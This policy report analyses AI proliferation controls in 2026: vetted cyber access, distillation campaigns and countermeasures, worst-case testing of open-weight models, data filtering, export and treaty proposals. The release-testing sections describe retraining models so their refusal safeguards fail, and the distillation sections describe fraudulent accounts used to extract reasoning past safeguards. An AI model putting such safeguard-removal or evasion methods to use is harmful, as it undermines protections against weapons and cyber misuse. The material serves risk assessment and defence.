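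The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. The table shows its progress on the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

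| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| Security specialists had checked them | 1,752 |
| The specialists found them to be real | 1,587 |
| The specialists agreed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had fixed them | 75 |

(The 530 include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them.)

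A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected the scan to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if maintainers made all 75 fixes in those six weeks, their pace was about 50 a month, and at that pace 3,900 fixes would take six and a half years. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. Fixing all 3,900 flaws within 12 months would take 325 fixes a month.

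That projection is too gloomy in some respects. Most of the reports were recent, maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic probably missed some fixes that nobody announced. But a fix helps only once people install it, which can take a long time, as it did with WannaCry.

Companies that own their code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with a security tool based on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. So in the spring of 2026 the main shortage was of people to check and repair code. A longer delay would not have helped much unless somebody paid for more of them. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

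### Who chooses the chosen few

About 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). A private company chose these firms, some of which are among the richest in the world. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, objects that AI companies now do a regulator's job by deciding who learns what about dangerous capabilities, but are accountable to no one.

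Outsiders cannot easily examine how companies choose who gets access. OpenAI declined to name the organisations that tested Astra's full cyber functions (Fortune, 2026). When Google restricted an earlier cyber model in July, it published no selection criteria (TechRepublic, *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*, 2026). A regional hospital that wants access may not know what it would have to show to qualify.

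Defenders of restricted access argue that general release would be worse. The independent developer Simon Willison thought the restriction on Mythos sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). Anthropic says it chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Everyone who uses Firefox, for example, benefits when Mozilla fixes it.

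This reply works well for shared software and less well for private systems. One Glasswing bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but that didn't protect customers of other banks. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best cyber tools, so 200 firms were at most about one in a thousand of them.

Governments also gain a privileged position, since they get early access and can order a model withdrawn. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No public evidence connects that dispute with the June order, but the dispute shows why a company might fear unlimited government power over its releases. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would remove much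 of the objection with little loss of security. In the 1990s the United States gave most of these protections to exporters of ordinary dual-use goods but not to exporters of encryption.

### Training on another model's answers

Vetting a few hundred security teams does nothing about the millions of ordinary customers, any of whom can save a model's answers. Distillation turns those answers into training data. The developer of the weaker model, the "student", writes a large number of questions, puts them to the stronger "teacher", and discards the bad answers. A program can do much of the sorting in mathematics and coding, where it can check whether an answer works. The developer then trains the student to make each remaining answer more likely. For a question x and an answer made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training reduces

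loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives it a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90% it adds only 0.1.

AI companies routinely train models on the answers of their own existing models to make cheaper versions. They object when a competitor does this without permission, which their terms of service forbid.

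Training a model on another model's answers copies style much more easily than broad knowledge. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, because the small models had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone, but more careful tests showed that the training had hardly improved their accuracy on subjects the answers didn't cover. A model learns most of its facts in pre-training, and a collection of answers is far too small to replace that.

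Reasoning transfers much better. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with its R1 model. One of these models solved 72.6% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by trial and error. The written reasoning behind a mathematics answer gives the smaller model hundreds of steps to learn from, including fresh starts after mistakes, whereas the answer alone may be a single number. A company that displays its model's full reasoning therefore gives away some of its most useful training data.

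### The alleged campaigns

The House Select Committee on the CCP has collected the main accusations of distillation, most of which come from the American companies. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude in "industrial-scale campaigns". OpenAI said that most of the distillation it detected appeared to come from China, with occasional cases from Russia. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and said such attacks were not limited to China.

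OpenAI had earlier told the committee that DeepSeek's employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that R1's phrasing and reasoning resembled those of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers at *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI, although its base model would have absorbed AI-written text already on the web. That could plausibly explain the similar phrasing, but it can't explain thousands of fraudulent accounts, if Anthropic has identified their owners correctly.

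At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it pre-trained its V3 model. That is far too little to build a frontier model from alone. But 16 million is also 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach its smaller models to reason, so the exchanges could be very useful in the last stage of training. This fits Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a several-fold saving in compute. Even with that saving, a follower would still need many chips.

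### What the countermeasures cost honest users

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, no more than a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, so limits on each account are a poor defence. To cut the total by 90%, Anthropic would have had to cap every account at 67 exchanges and would have lost many of its best customers.

Companies therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike, for instance by working through similar questions or sharing a payment method. To do that, they have to keep and compare customers' messages. Anthropic now stores all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to defend against jailbreaks and other complex attacks. It promises to use the data only for safety and to log every time an employee looks at it. The rule is still a problem for businesses that handle confidential records, and Forrester's *How Fable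 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns them about "potential government visibility". Companies can also mistake a university class doing the same assignment for a coordinated campaign.

Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but they also shut out people without the right documents and expose those with good reasons to stay anonymous. It would make sense to reserve strict checks for heavy use, as some experts have suggested for rented chips.

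OpenAI has hidden its reasoning models' full reasoning since it launched the first one in 2024 and shows a summary instead, partly for competitive reasons. This denies would-be copiers the most valuable material, but it also makes it harder for users to find the step where an answer went wrong and for outside researchers to study how a model reached a decision. When Fable 5's distillation classifier flags a suspected copier, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This approach is gentler because an honest customer flagged by mistake still gets a usable reply, while a copier gets a weaker model's answers to train on.

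The committee also wants Congress to fund a centre where AI companies can share warnings, much as the Australia Group's members tell one another about refused chemical sales. This would make it harder for a group banned by one company to move to another. But a customer wrongly flagged by one company could lose access to all of them, so the centre would need a quick way to correct mistakes.

### Treating distillation as espionage

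The committee would go beyond contracts and account bans. It wants the State Department to refer suitable cases to prosecutors under the laws on economic espionage and computer fraud, and BIS to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It also proposes to make "adversarial distillation" a category of controlled technology transfer, covering anyone who

- circumvents a model owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic limits,
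- uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or
- breaks terms of service that forbid using answers to build a competing system.

The first two describe deception, and there is a good case for punishing it. The third is much broader. It could turn a breach of contract into an export offence for an American start-up or student who trains a small model on answers they openly paid for. It would also let AI companies decide through their terms of service what the offence covers, and they have a strong incentive to forbid competition. Congress could avoid both problems by dropping the third part and leaving those disputes to contract law.

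Prosecutors would have trouble with the espionage laws as well. They would need the evidence of knowledge or intent that was missing in Linwei Ding's case, and a company that sells its model's answers to the public would struggle to argue that each one is a trade secret. Defendants in China are also out of reach of American courts. The government can put a company on the Entity List without a trial, but a listing mainly restricts what others can sell to that company, and BIS would have to establish that the restriction covers answers from a model that stays on American servers. The June order against Anthropic suggests that the government is willing to treat access to a model as an export, though it dropped the order before any court had tested it.

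## Deciding whether to publish a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights spreads AI with its owner's consent, unlike smuggling or theft. A company that hosts its model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its filters. It permanently loses those options once it publishes the weights, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Any checks therefore have to happen before publication.

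A careful developer tests the model with its safeguards removed, since a hostile user could remove them. It compares the results with what that user can already get and estimates how much harm publication would add. It then decides whether to release the weights, delay their release, or withhold them.

### Testing without the safeguards

In August 2025 OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the larger one. The researchers took the role of an attacker with skilled engineers and at least $1 million for computing, enough to retrain a model but not to build one. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They also trained it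 to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking exercises.

On one biology test, the release version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, the same model beat the human experts' score. A developer that had tested only the release version would have concluded that the model was harmless in the area where it was strongest. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often their models refused unsafe requests.

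In biology, OpenAI's "High" danger level means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below that level, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says an internal advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

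OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for weapons work. But it published enough of its method for others to copy. A release report that gives only refusal rates is a sign of carelessness, and so is a publication date the company set before anyone had seen the test results.

### Added risk, compared with what?

The added risk, usually called marginal risk, is

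expected harm if the weights are published − expected harm if they are not.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this test in 2024. They found that existing research was mostly too weak to apply it, because showing that a model gives dangerous information proves little if a search engine gives it too. The test is hard to reject in principle, but people disagree about what to put in the second term.

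| Baseline | What it does to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | Counts everything that AI adds, so the estimate is high |
| The best closed model, used by someone who gets past its safeguards | Makes most open models look harmless, but ignores the company's power to ban the user |
| The best open-weight model today | Counts only the latest improvement |
| The open-weight model that somebody will publish in a few months | Counts only the months gained, and only if that somebody really does publish |

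OpenAI gave particular weight to existing open-weight models, and on most biology tests one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. In a set of outside tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. That gap is probably overstated, because OpenAI had not retrained R1 in the same way. A less scrupulous developer could understate such a gap by testing its own model with safeguards in place against a rival's model with safeguards removed.

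When developers compare a new model with the best open model available, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose every release raises an amateur's chance of success by 10% over the previous best model. After eight releases, the chance has more than doubled (1.1⁸ = 2.1), although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. A developer therefore needs an absolute limit as well. OpenAI used both tests for gpt-oss, asking whether the model reached the High threshold and whether it was much better than other open models.

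With both measures, most decisions are fairly easy. If the stripped model is below the danger limit, the developer can publish it. If it is above the limit but no better than models people can already download, withholding it protects very little. The hard case is a model that is above the limit and better than anything available. It makes sense to delay publication if defenders can use the time, or to withhold the model if no defence is expected. The developer can still sell access to the model on its own servers, which gives customers much of the benefit.

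### The lag in hacking

The best open-weight models trail the closed ones by roughly four to ten months in general capability. In July 2026 AISI published its first measurements of this gap for hacking alone. It gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that need ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. It also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI then looked for the earlier closed model with similar results.

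| | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Simulated network | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Estimated cost of one long network run (about $85 for either Opus model) | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI sums this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The 4-to-7-month range describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the network, since it lost to a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall on a network from losing track of a long job rather than lacking hacking skill.

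AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that the results don't cover other capabilities, so they don't show that open models are 4 to 7 months behind in biology. The results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

In a later evaluation, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.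 In a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that K3 was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, but it recorded no verified solution in its hardest set of tasks.

Moonshot opened K3 to customers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The governments released their assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. That would have been far too little time to act on a bad result. A developer could easily leave a few months between launching a model on its own servers and publishing the weights, and set the publication date only after outsiders have tested the model.

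### Can a safeguard survive publication?

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests as a final step. The underlying knowledge stays in the weights, and further training can make it accessible again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that others had consistently undone such protections within a few hundred training steps, sometimes far fewer. A user who means no harm can also remove a safeguard by adapting the model to a company's documents. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but added that users who run a model themselves can still circumvent its safeguards.

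O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models from the start. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the training data for some of them. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of terms common in research relevant to biological weapons, about 8% of all documents. A milder version passed some of these documents to a separate model and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

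The researchers measured knowledge with questions on subjects close to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Many were poor tests, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gave 46% correct, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess without seeing the question text. On a version where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss in other abilities.

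Then the researchers attacked the models by retraining them on 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. This is a good result, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips and cost roughly $100, at $3 an hour per chip. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could spend ten thousand times as much.

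Filtering has other limits. When given a text that contains the missing information, a filtered model can use it almost as well as an unfiltered one. A technique that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Teaching the models false information about the subject didn't help either. The filter must also be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and found no clear effect on the model's skill.

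Later results are similar but not conclusive. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that filtering training data cut a model's above-chance score on questions about dangerous weapons by a third, with little loss elsewhere. In December 2025 Igor Shilov and colleagues tried to confine dangerous knowledge to particular weights, which the developer deletes before release, so that not every document has to be labeled correctly. Relearning the deleted knowledge took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard method of making a model forget, but their models were tiny. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models.

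Filtering training data seems much more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out virology papers and still have a useful office assistant, but a model's ability to break into software comes from its ability to write and repair it.

### The case for publishing

Openness has several benefits that restricted access can't fully replace.

Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how data filtering affects them internally. If the weights are unpublished, researchers who rely on a company for access can study only what it allows.

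**Competition.** A November 2026 congressional report on why American companies use Chinese open models found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and few companies could afford to build such a product from scratch.

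**Privacy.** A hospital or law firm can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. Using a hosted model means sending data to the company that runs it, and companies now store traffic to catch misuse.

Publishing a model's weights gives users independence, because nobody can change or withdraw a copy they have downloaded. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 because of a government order. Users of an open model would have kept access, even in a country in a dispute with the US government.

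Letting anyone look for mistakes works less well for weights than for open source code, because hardly anyone can read weights and a correction doesn't reach the old copies. The better argument for publishing weights is that thousands of defenders can use an open model on their own software without applying to anyone. Independent researchers who were still waiting for access to Astra's cyber functions in November would benefit most. Nvidia has built an alliance of more than 230 members for open security tools, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

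### The case against, above a danger limit

Nearly all of these benefits come from models that are useful but not exceptionally dangerous, so hardly anyone wants to ban open weights altogether. Critics object to publishing a model that could, for instance, guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into ordinary company networks by itself.

Publishing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone at once, including people whom no vetted-access programme would accept. Many defenders also gain, but they need to find and repair every serious software flaw, while an attacker needs only one. The asymmetry is worse in biology, where defenders need physical protection such as vaccines, which a better model doesn't provide by itself.

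Waiting also lets a company publish a model's weights later if the danger turns out to be small, whereas it can't take back weights it has already published. When the evidence is poor, as it still is for biology, this is a strong reason to wait a few months and a weaker one to wait indefinitely. Waiting puts researchers, small companies and poorer countries at a disadvantage, and it keeps power with the few firms that hold the closed models.

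Defenders of openness argue that if one developer withholds its weights, another will publish an equally good model anyway. This is often true, but every developer can use the same argument to justify publishing.

### American policy

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, but practical support has been patchy. Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that open-weight AI was missing from a White House list of 15 critical technologies in August 2026.

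That month the White House also gave companies a framework for testing new models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which developers are asked to submit voluntarily. American open-weight models are exempt at first, though the government may review them if they make a breakthrough. The most capable American models are closed, which is a reason to start with those. But the exemption is backwards, because a company can still withdraw a closed model after a bad test and can't recall weights it has published.

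In July, Kimi K3 prompted a different argument, over whether to restrict Chinese open models. Officials considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the models' makers. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked against them. A former Commerce Department official thought the dispute was mostly about money. The companies' positions do closely match their commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The administration backed away from restrictions and turned to making American models more competitive.

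The Commerce Department had already circulated draft rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but other officials blocked them, according to an Axios report relayed by Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. The latest plan, described in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, is milder and would make companies such as Airbnb state publicly that they use Chinese models. It was unclear in November whether the plan had much support.

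Banning published models would do little to stop their spread. A source at a Chinese laboratory suggested to Nikkei Asia, cited by Business Standard, that Congress could make downloading and using the models illegal. Honest companies, which are not the danger, would obey such a law, but criminals would use copies already in circulation. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies made much the same point in a letter to the administration, according to The Week's *AI*. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

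The stronger argument for restrictions concerns American dependence on Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the congressional report, this figure leaves out companies that run the models privately. The figure may also overstate the share of open-weight models, since people who use such a service are often looking for the lowest price. Uren finds the report vague about specific security risks and prefers its proposal to build up American open models. That would reduce the dependence, but more companies would then be deciding whether to publish their models' weights.

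### European duties and Chinese restraint

The European Union regulates open models directly. Its AI Act exempts them from some documentation requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk". Developers of models that pose such a risk must test them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

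The Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ training operations lets through some strong models. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each token and each parameter the model uses on it. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, but it has to notice the danger first, and a decision made after publication would come too late.

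China could stop its companies from publishing weights but so far has not. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness against control. President Xi praised open source in a July speech but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Publishing has brought Chinese companies attention, investment and foreign users. It also suits firms that are short of chips, because customers run the models on their own hardware. American chip controls may therefore be helping to spread Chinese models by giving developers another reason to publish them.

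Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials have met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such limits, criminals would probably have to wait much longer for the next dangerous capability, though they would keep every model that Chinese companies had already published.

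## Getting other countries to hold the same line

The Chinese government will decide whether Chinese companies keep publishing their model weights, and most other controls also depend on governments that the United States can't command. The Netherlands licenses ASML's exports, and American inspectors can enter a Malaysian warehouse only if Malaysia agrees. When a supplier country doesn't adopt a control, buyers turn to its companies, and smugglers ship goods through transit countries that haven't adopted it.

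A country that adopts controls late can do as much damage as one that refuses to adopt them. The United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, but Japan's controls took effect only in July 2023 and the main Dutch ones that September. This gave Chinese factories most of a year to stock up on Japanese and Dutch machines.

Governments have roughly five ways to close such gaps:

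- Allies can pass matching controls, as Japan and the Netherlands did.
- The main suppliers can form a group with a common list, as exporters of nuclear equipment did.
- The United States can sell chips only to countries that accept its conditions.
- The leading powers can sign a treaty and let inspectors check it.
- States can threaten to sabotage any AI project they find intolerable, which requires no agreement.

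### Allies and suppliers

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay opposing the American controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants. Both still resist rules on how Chinese customers use the machines and on what their own citizens may do for those customers. Their companies lose a lot of business, so both countries have good reason to want a say in what goes on the list.

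A suppliers' group to coordinate controls would need few members, mainly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, already covers dual-use goods, but it is badly suited to the job because it decides by consensus, Russia is a member, and Taiwan is not. Members of a new group could warn one another about buyers they had refused, as members of the Australia Group do. But warnings are useful only if members issue them promptly, and the United States did not blacklist Megaspeed until seventeen months after Nvidia had banned it.

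### What outsiders would get

The three American camps that the Carnegie Endowment described would treat the rest of the world very differently.

Advocates of control would admit Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. They would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Those countries could presumably still buy AI services over the internet, but they wouldn't host the most important data centres. Advocates fear that a host government might steal the model weights or seize the building, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. This approach gives excluded countries the least access and the most reason to look for other suppliers. Carnegie notes that Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying advanced American chips, invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

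Under diffusion, the same countries could buy chips and build data centres with few checks. American companies would become established before Chinese competitors arrived, and customers would find it expensive to switch later. But with so few checks, sellers would learn little about where their chips end up.

The middle camp would bargain with each country. Some in it want conditions that directly concern AI, requiring buyers to report AI incidents, protect model weights, keep a register of chips and make data centres check their customers. Others would also ask for votes at the United Nations, military bases or looser ties to Huawei.

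Microsoft's partnership with G42, an Emirati technology company, shows how slow this can be. G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, but Microsoft still complained about the wait for licences. Emirati sources told Carnegie that China presented the delay as proof of American arrogance. Someone in the industry called country-by-country chip limits a "trustometer", because they would show every government how much Washington trusts it.

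The narrower conditions, such as a chip register in Abu Dhabi, seem much better because they make diversion harder. Demanding a country's vote at the United Nations does nothing to stop diversion and makes the security conditions look like a pretext. Washington also has to make these deals while Huawei has few chips to export.

### Malaysia and Singapore

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice to the authorities, to export or transship advanced American AI chips. Previously, forwarding a server to China could break American law without clearly breaking Malaysian law. In 2026 Malaysia added disclosure duties for data centres. These will help if officials compare what a data centre reports with import records and its electricity supply. A disclosure form alone would not have exposed the dummy servers described in the Super Micro indictment.

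Singapore's government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to obey the laws that apply to them. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would go. The fraud charges let Singapore act without accepting that American rules bind it.

The November 2026 rule still put both countries among the five that need special licences. A clear test for getting off that list would give them a reason to do more.

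### Containment and cartels

China's government sees the chip controls as an attempt to hold back its development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Beijing wants the United Nations to have the central role. That would suit China because it has many friends in the General Assembly but no seat in a Western suppliers' group.

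The Cairo Review essay accepts that the worry about terrorists using advanced AI was justified, but argues that Washington was wrong to turn controls meant for terrorists against all of China. It says the policy has cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked Chinese limits on rare earths and ignored what AI could do for medicine in China. It also says the policy has made a global safety agreement impossible and a crisis over Taiwan more likely, because Beijing might act if it thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage using chips made in Taiwan.

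Parts of the essay's argument are weak. It says that China's leading AI developers have little or no connection with the military, but the Pentagon lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The United States and China have also agreed to talk about AI safety while the chip controls remain in force. The point about Taiwan is harder to dismiss, and supporters of the controls rarely count it as a drawback.

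Countries that are not America's rivals have a different complaint, that the controls are unfair to those left out. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the nuclear system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without the bomb something in return. The charge would be more justified against a chip suppliers' group that offered outsiders nothing. Conditional access would partly address the complaint, provided that any country meeting the conditions actually gets the chips.

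### A treaty between the two leaders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led jointly by the United States and China. Barnett, whose work on lost options was discussed earlier, is a co-author. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with today's methods. Their treaty therefore binds the leading powers too, and is much stricter than the danger from terrorists alone would justify.

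Its core is a limit on training, measured in operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Declared in advance, using only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both agree in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

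DeepSeek's V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, would have been more than three times over the limit. People could go on using existing models.

#### Chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared site. This threshold is roughly a forty-seventh of the computing power that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies under the new American rule. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their present owners, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger site and use them remotely.

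Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so nobody could pass off working chips as scrap. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Normally only members could buy chips, which would give countries a reason to join.

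Taiwan would have to take part, but China would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

#### Research

The treaty would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The proposal presents this ban as undesirable but unavoidable. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would need only 10²² after 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would be monitoring, can do that in about a week.

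#### Enforcement

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. They would have to explain each action publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

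The treaty's inspection clause has a serious gap. The Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, must approve each inspection under this clause by consensus. As drafted, either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a model for the treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese intelligence services for independent checks, but their suspicions are a poor substitute for an on-site inspection.

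Other countries could also object to the training rule, since a French company planning a medium-sized run would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese official.

The treaty proposal admits that the treaty would give up America's lead, forgo useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. It suggests starting with confidence-building and transparency, which would be worthwhile even if the full treaty never followed.

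### What inspectors could and couldn't find

Scher and colleagues judge how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes. The table adds how much electricity each would need, at 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server plus a third more for cooling, and how long each would take to reach the banned level of training. The times are based on their assumption that chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed.

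| H100s | Electricity | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 167 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 megawatts | 1 day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 170 kilowatts | 4 months | May be quite difficult |
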